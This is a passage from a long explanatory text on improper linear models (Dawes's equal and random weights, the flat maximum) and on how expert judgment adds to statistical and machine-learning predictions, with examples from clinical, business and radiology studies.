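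Dawes (1979) calls a weighted sum a *proper linear model* if its weights were chosen to make its predictions fit the criterion as well as possible, usually by regression on past outcomes. An *improper linear model* has weights set in some other way. They may all be equal, or come from intuition, chance or a regression on a judge's predictions. So Goldberg's models of clinicians and Burgess's count of favourable factors were both improper.

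When a physician asked whether such a model could predict how well he and his wife got along, Dawes suggested subtracting a couple's rate of fighting from their rate of lovemaking. In a colleague's records of 42 couples in Missouri, all 12 unhappy couples argued more often than they made love, but only two of the 30 happy couples did. Among 27 people in Oregon, the difference between the two rates correlated .40 with ratings of happiness, although neither rate was a significant predictor alone. Harford (2026), in *The surprising power of simple predictions*, points out that choosing the variables takes some expertise, since nobody would have proposed predicting happiness from monthly rainfall in Nigeria.

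### Random weights against judges

Dawes and Corrigan published the full comparison in 1974, using five data sets. They first reversed cues where necessary, so that a higher value always predicted a higher criterion. They also standardized each cue by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, because otherwise test scores in the hundreds would outweigh grade averages between 3 and 4. For each cue's weight, they drew a number from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 and dropped any minus sign. They built 10,000 such formulas for each data set and averaged their validities. Weights drawn from a uniform distribution gave essentially the same results.

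| What the judges predicted | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression, tested on new cases | Regression, same cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | .28 | .31 | .30 | .34 | .46 | .46 |
| First-year grades (Illinois judges) | .33 | .50 | .51 | .60 | .57 | .69 |
| First-year grades (Oregon judges) | .37 | .43 | .51 | .60 | .57 | .69 |
| Later faculty ratings | .19 | .25 | .39 | .48 | .38 | .54 |
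| Worth of ellipses | .84 | .89 | .84 | .97 | – | .97 |

Random weights did at least as well as the judges in every row. They did clearly better than the models of the judges in two rows, clearly worse in one (the ellipses), and about the same in the others. Equal weights beat the judges and their models in every row. They also beat regression on new cases in three of the four rows where Dawes gives both figures. The exception is the psychiatric diagnoses, where the regression used 861 patients and only 11 cues.

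Equal weights must predict better than random formulas do on average. Every cue's random weight has the same expected size, so averaging the predictions of all the random formulas gives the equal-weight formula's prediction. Each random formula correlates positively with the criterion, and averaging them cancels some of their separate errors, which is also why Goldberg's 29 clinicians predicted better together than individually.

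### The flat maximum

The simplest case has one standardized cue X, with validity r, and a standardized criterion Y. If the formula predicts aX, its mean squared error is

avg(Y − aX)² = 1 − 2ar + a² = (1 − r²) + (a − r)².

The best weight is r, and using a different weight increases the error by only the square of the difference. In an example from the 1972 paper, r is .71, and setting the weight .3 too high or too low, a mistake of more than 40%, raises the error from .50 to .59. In *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, Wainer (1976) gives an example in which the best weight is .90 and any weight between .80 and 1.00 adds at most 1% of the criterion's variation to the error. Psychologists call this a *flat maximum* because a graph of accuracy against the weight is nearly level around its peak.

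With several cues, only the proportions between the weights affect the correlation. The residual of a regression is uncorrelated with any weighted sum of the cues, which gives

validity of any weighted sum = R<sub>e</sub> × (its correlation with the best weighted sum).

When the weights come from a judge, the second factor is G. The loss from rough weights therefore depends on how highly two weighted sums of the same cues correlate. As in the earlier example of grades and test scores, X + 2Y and 2X + Y correlate .80 when the two standardized cues are uncorrelated, and more highly when the cues are positively correlated. Even with uncorrelated cues, the equally weighted sum X + Y correlates .95 with either of them. If one of those two sums were the best formula and had a validity of .50, equal weights would have a validity of .47.

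Wainer tried to prove that this holds generally. He considered k uncorrelated cues whose true weights are spread evenly between .25 and .75, and calculated that equal weights of .5 would explain on average k/96 less of the criterion's variation than the true weights. The loss is actually twice that, because each cue adds the squared distance between its true weight and .5, which averages .5²/12 = 1/48. More seriously, the theorem can apply to three cues at most, because Rozeboom (1979) found in *Sensitivity of a Linear Composite of Predictor Items to Differential Item Weighting* that four uncorrelated cues with weights spread this way would explain more than 100% of the variation.

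Rozeboom replaced it with an approximation for any number of cues. Let v be the standard deviation of the best weights divided by their mean, which measures how uneven they are. Let M be the number of standardized cues, and r̄<sub>x</sub> the average correlation between them. Then

For standardized cues, the squared correlation between the equal-weight sum and the best sum is approximately 1/(1 + v²(1 − α)), where α = M r̄<sub>x</sub>/(1 + (M − 1) r̄<sub>x</sub>), M is the number of cues, r̄<sub>x</sub> is the average correlation between them, and v is the standard deviation of the best weights divided by their mean.

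When ten cues have very uneven best weights, with a standard deviation equal to their mean (v = 1), the equal-weight sum correlates about .71 with the best-weighted sum if the cues are uncorrelated. That correlation rises to about .92 if the cues correlate .3 with each other on average. Rough weights are therefore safest when there are many overlapping cues.

Rozeboom warned that this is only an average over the ways the weights could be uneven. Suppose the ten cues form two unrelated groups of five, one measuring ability and the other health, with correlations of .6 inside each group. The formula gives an expected correlation of .91. But if the criterion depends only on ability, with equal weights for those five cues, the sum of all ten cues has a correlation of only .71 with the best-weighted sum.

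### How accurate an equal-weight sum can be

The validity of an equal-weight sum depends on only two averages. Suppose the M standardized cues have an average validity of r̄<sub>y</sub>. The covariance of their sum with the standardized criterion is the sum of their validities, M r̄<sub>y</sub>. The variance of the sum consists of M variances of 1 and M(M − 1) covariances that average r̄<sub>x</sub>. Dividing the covariance by the standard deviation gives

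**validity of the equal-weight sum = M r̄<sub>y</sub>/√(M + M(M − 1) r̄<sub>x</sub>)**

For example, the sum of four cues that each have a validity of .30 and correlate .20 with each other has a validity of 1.2/√6.4 = .47. That would rise to .60 if the cues were uncorrelated and fall to .30, the validity of one cue alone, if they were perfect copies of one another.

Dawes ended his 1972 paper by asking how weak a cue must be before adding it does harm. In the formula, a fifth cue that also correlates .20 with the others makes the variance of the sum 9, so the validity becomes (1.2 + r)/3, where r is the new cue's validity. That exceeds .47 only if r is above about .22. Adding a weaker cue would lower the sum's validity, whereas a regression with enough data could still benefit from it by giving it a small weight.

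### What this implies about judges

Dawes concluded that a model of a judge succeeds mainly because it is consistent and its weights have the right signs. Any other weights with the right signs would do about as well. In 1972 he hedged this conclusion because he wasn't ready to give up "that beautiful Pythagorean idea" that a model distils the essence of expertise, but by 1979 he was more confident in it. The result also gave him another reason not to infer how a judge thinks from a regression, since almost any weights would reproduce the judge's answers fairly well.

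The comparison was slightly unfair to the judges because the researchers gave the random formulas the correct signs, while a model of a judge kept any sign that the judge had got wrong. Dawes and Corrigan recognised that knowing which cues matter, and in which direction, is a large part of expertise. They thought the trick was to know what to look at and then "know how to add".

In *Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency*, Yu and Kuncel (2020) tested how much of the judges' disadvantage comes from inconsistency. They used old records from a consulting firm whose psychologists had assessed 847 candidates for management jobs at two companies. The psychologists rated each candidate on seven qualities, such as leadership and communication, and then gave an overall rating. The criterion was a supervisor's later rating of the person's work. Yu and Kuncel compared how well the overall ratings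 predicted it with how well formulas that combined the seven ratings did.

One simulation applied a single set of random weights, all between 0 and .5, to every candidate. The other drew a new set from the same range for each candidate, which imitates a judge with no consistent policy. Each simulation ran 10,000 times.

| Method | Company A (231 candidates) | Company B, 1980–88 (195) | Company B, 1989–99 (421) |
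|---|---|---|---|
| Psychologists' overall ratings | .17 | .16 | .13 |
| New random weights for each candidate | .09 | .16 | .12 |
| One set of random weights for everyone | .18 | .34 | .24 |
| Equal weights | .19 | .33 | .22 |
| Regression, fitted to the same candidates | .25 | .40 | .30 |

When applied to everyone, all 10,000 sets of random weights beat the psychologists at Company B, and 77% did at Company A. At Company B, the psychologists did little or no better than random weights that changed with every candidate. Extreme inconsistency could explain this, but there are other possible explanations. About two dozen psychologists worked in each sample, and each may have been consistent while using different weights from the others. Or they may have consistently relied on something irrelevant outside the seven ratings, such as charm. In either case, adding up the seven ratings would have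 predicted better than the psychologists did.

### When fitted weights win

The main advantage of equal weights is that nobody has to estimate them. Regression estimates its weights from past cases, and the errors in those estimates add roughly (1 − R²)k/n to the mean squared error on new cases. Here n is the number of past cases, k the number of cues and R the validity of the best possible weights. Equal weights add a fixed loss of R²(1 − c²), where c is their sum's correlation with the best sum. The two losses are equal when

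n/k ≈ (1 − R²)/(R²(1 − c²)).

If R is .50 and c is .90, regression needs about 16 cases per cue to predict better than equal weights. This fits the rule of 15 or 20 cases per cue that Dawes took from several computer simulations. But if R is .50 and c is .95, regression needs 31 cases per cue, and if R is .80 and c is .90, it needs only three. In the table from Dawes, the regression for first-year grades had at most nine cases per cue and predicted worse than equal weights, while the one for psychiatric diagnoses had 78 and predicted better.

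Einhorn and Hogarth, who analysed the problem in 1975, also favoured equal weights for small samples, but would abandon them once a sample was large enough to show that the true weights differ. Wainer disagreed, arguing that equal weights lose little even when the true weights are known. The formula above supports Einhorn and Hogarth, as long as the gain is worth the effort of collecting the data, because the estimation error shrinks towards zero as cases accumulate but the loss from equal weights doesn't.

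#### Cues that conflict

Equal weights can fail badly when the cues are negatively correlated. McClelland's *Equal versus Differential Weighting for Multiattribute Decisions* (1978) shows that negative correlations are common when someone has to choose among options. Applicants with high test scores tend to have high grades too, but choosing an applicant who is better on both is easy without a formula. The hard choices are between applicants who are each better on one cue, and among those applicants the two cues are negatively correlated.

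McClelland considers two cues that correlate −.93, which is typical of such trade-offs. If the true weights are .75 and .25, the equal-weight sum accounts for only about 12% of the variation in the options' true value. With uncorrelated cues, it would account for about 80%.

Dawes and McClelland drew opposite lessons from the same case. In 1974 the Denver police wanted a bullet that would stop an attacker more reliably, and civil rights groups feared that it would cause worse injuries. Hammond and Adelman asked policymakers what mattered, and asked ballistics experts to rate bullets on stopping power, severity of injury and danger to bystanders. The policymakers couldn't agree on weights, so Hammond and Adelman used equal ones. They found a bullet that was better than the current one on all three measures, and the city adopted it. Dawes presents this as a success for equal weights.

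McClelland points out that stopping power and low risk of injury correlated −.98 across the bullets. Only three of the 80 bullets could rank first, whatever the weights. If stopping power deserved a weight of .7, the bullet chosen by equal weighting had only 65% of the value of the best one. Using equal weights ended a political deadlock and improved on the old bullet, but it also settled a question of values that the policymakers had left open. McClelland suggests ranking the cues by importance and basing the weights on the ranks, which takes little effort and avoids most of the loss.

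#### One strong cue

If one cue is much better than the rest, adding the others with equal weight dilutes it. Three uncorrelated cues with validities of .60, .10 and .10 give an equal-weight sum with a validity of .46, which is worse than using the first cue alone. The sum also does worse when the cues overlap. With validities of .50, .40 and .40, its validity is .75 if the cues are uncorrelated but only .47 if each pair correlates .8, which is below the first cue's .50.

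In *Ignoring information in binary choice with continuous variables*, Hogarth and Karelaia (2004) derived these conditions for choices between two options. They started from studies by Gigerenzer and colleagues of take-the-best, a rule that checks the cues from most to least valid and decides by the first one on which the options differ. Across 20 data sets, with cues coded as yes or no, take-the-best chose correctly in 71% of new cases, equal weights in 69% and regression in 68%. With the cues' exact values, take-the-best and regression both chose correctly in 76%.

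In the bankruptcy study, the ratio of assets to liabilities is a strong cue of this kind. Dawes noticed that it correctly classified 48 of Libby's 60 firms, compared with 44.4 for the average loan officer. Only nine of the 43 officers did better than the ratio. But someone has to know in advance which cue is strong, and that usually takes outcome data or an expert.

#### Cues that reverse direction

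Weighted sums predicted the ellipses' worth well because that worth rose with each feature, whatever the values of the other two. Dawes calls such a relationship *conditionally monotone*. Measurement error also helps, because it blurs sharp thresholds into gradual slopes that a weighted sum can approximate.

Equal weighting fails when the direction of one cue's effect depends on another cue. Suppose a drug helps patients with one gene variant as much as it harms patients without it, and the two groups are equally large. The best single weight for "took the drug" is then zero, because neither a positive nor a negative weight is right for both groups. A formula that includes the combination of drug and gene could predict well, but equal weighting of the separate cues would not.

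### Technical objections

Dawes went back to the individual results because some critics suspected that averaging the judges' validities hid a few outstanding judges. Only five of Goldberg's 29 clinicians did better than equal weights, and none did better than the regression. None of the Illinois students beat equal weights, and he found the same at Oregon. Critics then said that other experts would have done better, which Dawes called "arguing from a vacuum" because they didn't produce any such experts.

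Remus and Jenicke also objected to judging the psychiatric diagnoses by correlation, because mistaking a neurotic patient for a psychotic one must do some harm. Dawes replied that they hadn't named any harm that would make the clinicians look better than the formulas. That answers the suggestion that judges might outperform formulas under another measure. But a hospital, like a parole board, needs a cut-off as well as a ranking, and must set that cut-off from outcome data or an expert's guess.

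McClelland has a different objection to correlation. It reflects how well a formula ranks all the options, but someone choosing only one needs the formula to identify the best. He therefore compares the value of the option a formula picks with the value of the best option. In one example, equal weights picked a car worth 59 points on the Automobile Club of Southern California's scale, when the best car was worth 68.

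Another objection was that grades and diagnoses are short-term criteria, and that judges might do better than formulas at predicting important outcomes in the distant future. Dawes answered that distant outcomes are harder for everyone to predict, so judges could overtake formulas only if their accuracy declined more slowly, and nobody had explained why it would. His argument is persuasive about judges, but it doesn't show that the same cues, with the same signs, will predict distant outcomes. The qualities that earn good first-year grades may have little to do with a good career twenty years later.

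### Large data sets and machine learning

Modern machine learning often has thousands or millions of cases, so equal weights lose the advantage they have when samples are too small to estimate weights accurately. It also works with images and text, for which nobody could write an equal-weight formula. A single pixel in an X-ray can't sensibly be given a positive or negative sign, because a bright spot may mean disease in one place and healthy bone in another. A system that learns from images or text works out its own cues, whereas people chose the cues in Dawes's studies.

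When people have already reduced each case to a short list of meaningful cues, more complex methods add less. The 2006 article *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress* argues that simple combinations such as equal weights achieve most of the possible gain. *Why Linear Models Can Still Work in a Complex and Changing World* (2026) cites a systematic review of clinical prediction that found no benefit of machine learning over logistic regression, a form of regression for yes-or-no outcomes. Logistic regression fits its weights to outcomes, so the review supports weighted sums but not equal weights in particular.

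Machine learning also offers a way to combine simple weights with regression. *Notes on "The Superiority of Simple Alternatives to Regression"* (2018), a blog post, criticizes a later paper that favours simple weights for treating regression as merely too complicated. The post points out that equal weights are an extreme form of *regularization*, which means accepting some bias in the weights so that they vary less from sample to sample. The usual method, ridge regression, pulls every weight towards zero, and if the pull is too strong the formula predicts no better than chance. *Robust priors for regularized regression* (2020) describes a version that pulls the weights towards equality instead. It behaves like a simple sum when there is little data and approaches ordinary regression when there is a lot. Versions that start from simple rules in this way held up best in the paper's tests.

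More data help only if the old cases still resemble the new ones. Harford describes a 2009 study in which DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal compared dividing money equally among investments with using theoretically optimal weights calculated from past returns. For 50 assets, they estimated that an investor would need about five centuries of data before the calculated weights reliably did better, and companies and markets change far faster than that.

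## Putting the human judgment into the formula

All of these formulas depend on human judgment. Someone chose Burgess's 21 factors, and interviewers rated the Pennsylvania prisoners' potential for assault. If people are good at noticing things and bad at combining them, as Dawes believed, it makes sense to have a person make the judgments and a formula combine them. The person can rate separate features of a case or make an overall prediction that the formula treats as one more cue. Either way, the benefit depends on whether the person knows something that the other cues don't contain.

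### Sawyer's eight methods

In 1966 the psychologist Jack Sawyer pointed out that reviews of the controversy had looked at who combined the data and neglected who collected them. He sorted prediction methods by both.

| Source of the information | A person combines it | A formula combines it |
|---|---|---|
| People's observations, such as interviews | Pure clinical | Trait ratings |
| Tests and records | Profile interpretation | Pure statistical |
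| Both | Clinical composite | Mechanical composite |
| Any of these, plus a finished prediction from the other method | Clinical synthesis | Mechanical synthesis |

The Pennsylvania interviewers read a file and met the prisoner, so their judgments were clinical composites. Goldberg's 29 clinicians saw only test scores, so they were interpreting profiles.

Sawyer reviewed 45 studies and found that formulas combined information at least as well as people did, whatever its source. The best predictions came from mechanical composites, which are formulas that use people's observations alongside test scores and records. People who saw the formula's prediction before making their own did no better than the formula. Sawyer concluded that clinicians contribute most by recording their observations as ratings that a formula can combine.

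The evidence for this conclusion was weaker than the evidence that formulas combine data well. The forty-five studies were spread over eight methods, so there were only a few for each. The outcomes being predicted also differed between studies, so a method could look good because researchers had tried it on easier problems.

### Experts rate and the formula adds

Einhorn's study of Hodgkin's disease compared one of these methods, trait ratings, with the same pathologists' overall judgments. A regression on their ratings of nine features predicted survival, but their overall ratings did not. Dawes adds that all 193 patients in the study later died, and that some of the overall ratings correlated with survival time in the wrong direction.

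The comparison gives the regression an advantage, because its weights were fitted to these patients' survival times, whereas the pathologists had to rely on what they had learned from earlier patients. They were also rating severity, which isn't quite the same as predicting survival. But in Yu and Kuncel's study of management candidates, a plain sum of the psychologists' ratings, with no fitted weights, beat their overall judgment.

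Dawes compares this kind of expertise to chess. A grand master considers no more moves than a lesser expert does but knows which ones to look at.

The Denver police chief had recommended a hollow-point bullet, which opponents said was an outlawed "dum-dum" bullet. Both sides turned to ballistics experts and argued about particular bullets, so politicians ended up making claims about ballistics while ballistics experts made claims about policy. Hammond and Adelman separated the policy judgments from the ballistics judgments. Policymakers named the dimensions that mattered, ballistics experts rated the bullets on them, and a formula added up the results.

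The ratings also showed that the sides disagreed less than they thought. The risks of injury and of harm to bystanders were almost the same, since both depended on how deeply a bullet penetrated, while stopping power depended more on the width of the entry wound. A bullet could therefore have more stopping power and pose less risk than the one in use. The bullet the city adopted was also less likely to cause injury than the one the chief had recommended. Dawes adds that all but eight bullets were inferior to some other bullet, so any set of weights would have picked one of those eight. McClelland's complaint that equal weights settled a question of values by default applies to the choice among them.

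Experts can also help before the first case arrives. According to the review *A Psychologically Informed Approach to "Actuarial" Decision Making* (2024), they can help to define the features a model uses, set its starting assumptions and decide what data to collect. *Can Physician Expertise Improve Machine Learning Identification of Delirium?* (2026) gives an example from six Toronto hospitals. Physicians took part throughout the development of a model that detects delirium, which predicted more accurately than standard machine learning. Neither physician expertise alone nor better-designed features alone achieved comparable results.

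### How much a second prediction adds

Suppose a person and a model each make an overall prediction for the same cases. Let r<sub>h</sub> be the person's validity, r<sub>m</sub> the model's validity, and p the correlation between their predictions. If we rescale the predictions and the criterion to mean 0 and variance 1, we can split the person's prediction h into p × m, the part that the model's prediction m accounts for, and a remainder h − p × m.

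The remainder is uncorrelated with the model's prediction. Its variance is 1 − p², and its covariance with the criterion is r<sub>h</sub> − p r<sub>m</sub>. Because the model's prediction and the remainder are uncorrelated, the shares of variation they explain simply add up:

R² = r<sub>m</sub>² + (r<sub>h</sub> − p r<sub>m</sub>)²/(1 − p²)

Putting everything over the same denominator gives the usual form,

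**R² = (r<sub>h</sub>² + r<sub>m</sub>² − 2 r<sub>h</sub> r<sub>m</sub> p)/(1 − p²),**

where R is the validity of the best weighted sum of the two predictions. The difference between R and r<sub>m</sub> is the person's *incremental validity*, the accuracy they add to a prediction that already uses the model.

Suppose a model has a validity of r<sub>m</sub> = .50 and a person has a validity of r<sub>h</sub> = .35. If their predictions correlate p = .3, R² is (.1225 + .25 − .105)/.91 = .294, so R is .54. If they correlate .7, p r<sub>m</sub> is .35, the same as r<sub>h</sub>. The part of the person's judgment that the model's prediction doesn't account for is then unrelated to the outcome, so the person adds nothing. This happens whenever r<sub>h</sub> = p r<sub>m</sub>.

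A judge's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how much the judge adds to a model. A judge with a validity of .45 whose predictions correlate .9 with this model's would add nothing to it, while one with a validity of only .20 whose predictions are uncorrelated with the model's would raise the combined validity to .54.

Finding the best weights requires past outcomes. Without them, the obvious choice is to average the two rescaled predictions. The equal-weight formula with two cues gives

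validity of the average = (r<sub>h</sub> + r<sub>m</sub>)/√(2(1 + p)).

The average beats the model alone when

r<sub>h</sub> > r<sub>m</sub> × (√(2(1 + p)) − 1).

For a model with a validity of .50, the person needs a validity above .21 if the two predictions are uncorrelated, above .31 if they correlate .3, and above .42 if they correlate .7. The next table shows the results for the person whose validity is .35.

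| Correlation between person and model (p) | Model alone | Best weighted sum | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | .50 | .61 | .60 |
| .3 | .50 | .54 | .53 |
| .5 | .50 | .51 | .49 |
| .7 | .50 | .50 | .46 |
| .9 | .50 | .55 | .44 |

The average is better than the model only when p is below about .45. In the last row, where p is .9, the best combination improves again. The person mostly repeats the model there, and the remaining differences tend to be in the wrong direction, so the best formula gives the person a negative weight. Few organisations would use a colleague's opinion this way, and a negative weight from a small sample is often just chance.

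When p is .3, the average's validity is very close to the best possible, so the two fitted weights need about 90 past cases to predict better than the average, by the earlier rule for comparing equal weights with regression.

If the model is the best weighted sum of the recorded cues, then r<sub>h</sub> − p r<sub>m</sub> equals the residual term of the lens model equation, which contains C. For Goldberg's average clinician, that term was about .045, and p works out to about .52. Adding the clinician's rating to the regression would have raised its validity from .46 by less than .01. So an expert with a positive C may still add almost nothing to a good formula.

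### Managers and database models

Business forecasters have done better than Goldberg's clinicians. In *Database Models and Managerial Intuition*, Blattberg and Hoch (1990) compared managers' forecasts with those of a simple statistical model in five settings. The managers predicted, for example, catalogue sales of fashion items and how many customers would redeem a coupon.

To isolate a manager's intuition, they regressed the manager's forecasts on the variables in the model. The part of the forecasts that those variables could not explain was intuition mixed with random error. If adding this remainder to the model improves its predictions of actual sales, some of the intuition must be valid.

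The combination of manager and model predicted better than either alone in all five settings. On average, its R² was .09 higher than that of the better single source, an improvement of 16%, which Blattberg and Hoch checked by cross-validation. These two figures imply that the better source had an R² of about .56, or a validity of .75, and that the combination had a validity of about .81. This gain would arise, for example, if the model's validity were .75, the manager's were .63, and their forecasts correlated .5. A plain average of those two forecasts would have a validity of .80, so Blattberg and Hoch's rule of thumb, "50% Model + 50% Manager", looks sensible.

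The managers were useful partly because they could have information that the models lacked. A model built from a company's database contains only what the company has recorded, but a buyer may also have seen the season's fashions or heard about a competitor's plans. Goldberg's clinicians had no such advantage because they saw only the test scores that went into the formula.

*Combining SKU-level sales forecasts from models and experts* (2009) applies the half-and-half rule to many more forecasts. A pharmaceutical firm in the Netherlands had a program that predicted each product's monthly sales from past sales alone. About 50 local experts in 37 countries received these predictions and then made their own. The study covers forecasts from October 2004 to October 2006, for one to 12 months ahead. For each country and number of months ahead, the researchers tried 21 ways of dividing the weight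 between model and expert, from all expert to all model, and picked the one with the smallest error.

A mixture of the expert and the model was best in 89% of the 444 comparisons, the expert alone in about 5%, and the model alone in about 6%. These figures overstate the case for mixing, because the researchers chose the weights after seeing the sales, and 19 of the 21 candidate weights were mixtures. The more useful finding is that the average best weight was close to one half, although it varied a lot between countries.

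Because the experts had already seen the model's forecast, the half-and-half rule accepts half of each adjustment they made to it. If the model predicts sales of 1,000 boxes and the expert raises that to 1,200, equal weights give 1,100. The experts tended to forecast higher sales than the model did, especially for the next few months, and about 35% of their short-range forecasts moved away from the model's in the wrong direction. In those cases, halving the adjustment reduces the error it adds.

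Averaging works best when the two forecasts fall on opposite sides of the true figure, which forecasters call *bracketing*. Suppose actual sales are 100, the model predicts 90 and the expert predicts 120. The errors are 10 and 20, but the average forecast is 105, an error of 5. If the model predicts 110 instead, the average is 115, and its error of 15 is worse than the model's 10. Bracketing occurred in only about 27% of the short-range forecasts. At most forecast horizons, equal weights were closer to the best weights in countries where bracketing was more common.

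### Who holds which information

Yaniv and Hogarth (1993), in *Judgmental Versus Statistical Prediction*, argued that how well people do against a model depends on how much contextual information there is and whether both have it. This accounts for the difference between the clinicians and the managers. Under Meehl's ground rules, the person and the model receive the same information, which leaves the person with little to add. When only the person knows the context, they can improve the prediction even if they are less accurate than the model.

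Before an organisation stops consulting its experts, it should therefore check whether they know anything the formula lacks. Comparing average accuracy is not enough, because a formula can beat an expert who still has useful knowledge that it lacks. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) gives a simple example. An outcome depends equally on two quantities, X and U, plus chance. An algorithm sees only X and uses it perfectly. An expert sees both but notices only whether each is high or low, and also makes random errors. The algorithm can predict much better, even after the expert's predictions are rescaled as favourably as possible. But the expert's predictions still contain information about U, which no algorithm that sees only X can supply.

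### Testing what doctors know

Alur and colleagues developed a test for such information. It doesn't require a model of how the expert thinks.

1. The researchers pair up cases whose recorded data are identical, or as close to identical as possible.
2. They measure how many errors the expert made on these cases.
3. For each pair, they toss a coin and, if it comes up heads, swap the expert's two predictions.
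4. They count the errors again, then repeat the coin tosses many times.

If the expert relies only on the recorded data and on whim, a swap is as likely to reduce the errors as to increase them. If the expert's real predictions have fewer errors than nearly all the shuffled ones, the expert must have used information that isn't in the recorded data.

They tried the test on 3,617 patients who came to the emergency departments of three American hospitals between 2014 and 2018 with acute bleeding in the digestive tract. Doctors had to decide whom to admit. A standard formula, the Glasgow-Blatchford Score, adds up points for facts such as blood pressure, haemoglobin and liver disease, for a total from 0 to 23. Guidelines suggest that patients who score 0 or 1 can safely go home. The researchers counted an admission as correct if the patient needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding or died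 within 30 days, and a discharge as wrong if the patient died or returned to hospital within 30 days.

| Rule | Patients admitted | Correct decisions | Patients with a bad outcome who were admitted | Other patients sent home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' decisions | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Admit if score is above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Admit if score is above 2 | 73% | 66% | 97% | 43% |
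| Admit if score is above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

The doctors admitted many patients who turned out not to need it. A cut-off of 1 would have avoided some of those admissions while missing very few serious cases. By this comparison, the hospitals might as well have used the score alone.

The swapping test gave a different answer. Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical values on the score's nine inputs, swapping the doctors' decisions would have increased the errors in 42 pairs and reduced them in two. In the other pairs a swap made no difference, usually because the doctors had made the same decision for both patients. Chance alone would very rarely produce such a lopsided result. The doctors might have used information that isn't in the score, such as whether a patient was taking blood thinners, which make bleeding worse.

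The doctors' extra knowledge was modest. If they had chosen at random in the 44 pairs where a swap mattered, they would have got about 22 right instead of 42. Each wrong pair contains two errors, so their knowledge prevented about 40 errors among 2,000 patients. It might have prevented more if they had not admitted nearly everyone.

The test also shows only that the doctors used something beyond the nine inputs as the score encodes them. The score puts blood pressure into three bands, for example, so a doctor who responds to the exact reading has an advantage that a better formula could remove. Alur and colleagues tried other ways of defining the inputs and got similar results. Another weakness is that a doctor's decision could affect the outcome, since a patient in hospital is more likely to receive urgent treatment. In these hospitals a different specialist usually decided on that treatment,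 which reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it.

### Using judgment where algorithms can't tell cases apart

Even if a hospital knows that doctors have extra information, it still has to work out which patients they should see. In *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024) sorted 2,893 of the same patients into 669 groups with identical inputs. Most groups had only a handful of patients, too few to tell reliably where the doctors' opinions helped. When the researchers grouped patients by their total score instead, the doctors' decisions still predicted bad outcomes at most scores, including those just above and below the cut-off of 2.

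They grouped together patients whom no algorithm of a chosen type could usefully separate. They used short decision trees, which ask at most three questions about a patient, and ended up with seven groups. Within each group, a hospital can check whether the doctors' decisions are related to the outcomes, ask for a doctor's opinion if they are, and rely on the algorithm if they aren't.

Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, prove that this method can only help, provided there are enough data to find the groups. If no algorithm of the chosen type makes predictions related to the outcome within a group, none can do much better there than predicting the group's average. Compared with predicting that average, a regression of the outcome Y on the expert's prediction h lowers the mean squared error by Cov(Y, h)²/Var(h). The variance of a prediction between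 0 and 1 is at most 1/4, so the gain is at least 4 × Cov(Y, h)². If the expert's predictions are unrelated to the outcome, the regression gives them a weight of zero and there is no gain.

They tested this on 500 chest X-rays, with eight leading algorithms and three radiologists looking for a collapsed lung. Overall, the radiologists were about as accurate as the algorithms. But all eight algorithms classified 148 patients (29.6%) as ill, and the radiologists correctly recognised some of these patients as healthy. Alur and colleagues say the radiologists outperformed every algorithm in this group, as measured by a correlation.

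The advantage nearly vanishes when measured by correct diagnoses. The published rates imply that 106 of the 148 patients were ill. The algorithms called everyone ill, so they were right 106 times. The radiologists missed some of the ill patients, so two of them were right 107 times each and the third was right 97 times.

The radiologists' opinions were still useful as an input. When the first radiologist reported a collapsed lung, 79% of the patients in this group had one, compared with 49% when the radiologist reported none. A formula could use the report to raise or lower its risk estimate from the group's average of 72%, which would cut the mean squared error from about .203 to .187. Letting the radiologist decide these cases would lose most of that information, since about half of the patients the radiologist cleared had a collapsed lung.

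In this study, the majority vote of five other radiologists counted as the true diagnosis. The three radiologists may therefore have agreed with it partly because radiologists share habits, much as the hospital staff in Goldberg's data read test scores the way the clinicians did.

In another test, human judges and an algorithm used photographs of groups who had just tried to solve an escape room puzzle to predict which groups had succeeded. The algorithm, which used 33 features of each photograph, such as the number of people and their ages, was right 72.2% of the time, compared with 67.3% for the best group of judges. But the judges' answers helped to predict success among photographs that the algorithm rated alike. The judges could see the whole picture, including people's faces, while the algorithm had only the list of features. A system that analyses the photographs directly might make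 the judges' help unnecessary.

### Measuring the value of information

The swapping test gives a yes-or-no answer, whereas Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, measure how much each source could add. They imagine an ideal decision-maker who knows from past data how every prediction relates to the outcome. The value of the human information is how much this person's score improves when they have the human's predictions as well as the model's. If the score is based on squared error and all the relationships are linear, this improvement equals the two-source formula's gain in R² multiplied by the variance of the outcome.

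Guo and colleagues compared radiologists' written reports with five image models trained on 12,228 chest X-rays. They used blood tests related to heart problems as the criterion, which avoids checking radiologists against other radiologists. The reports and each model contained information about the test results that the other lacked.

Another example concerns videos that may be deepfakes, meaning that software has altered them to look real. Guo and colleagues used the judgments of 5,524 people from an earlier experiment. The available information included seven features of each video, such as blurriness and whether a face flickers. The AI's predictions contained about 65% of all the available information, and people's unaided judgments contained about 15%. When people saw the AI's prediction and revised their judgments, the revised judgments contained only about 30%, so people lost most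 of the AI's information when they combined it with their own judgment.

Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2024), in *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration*, used the same data to identify which information each side missed. They found that a flickering face was the feature that people used least well and the AI used best. People made more use than the AI did of whether the video showed someone with dark skin. An organisation could respond by training people to look for flicker, or by adding the dark-skin feature to the model.

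The measure can also help in choosing a model. In an experiment with 421 people, Guo and colleagues built two AI systems that predicted house prices about equally well, with average errors of 14.3% and 14.5%. One of them used two features that the participants saw only under meaningless labels. The participants improved their estimates by 6.2 percentage points with that system's advice and by 6.0 with the other's. This difference is in the expected direction but very small, and the researchers had designed the task so that one system would add information the participants lacked.

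### Judgment that is already in the data

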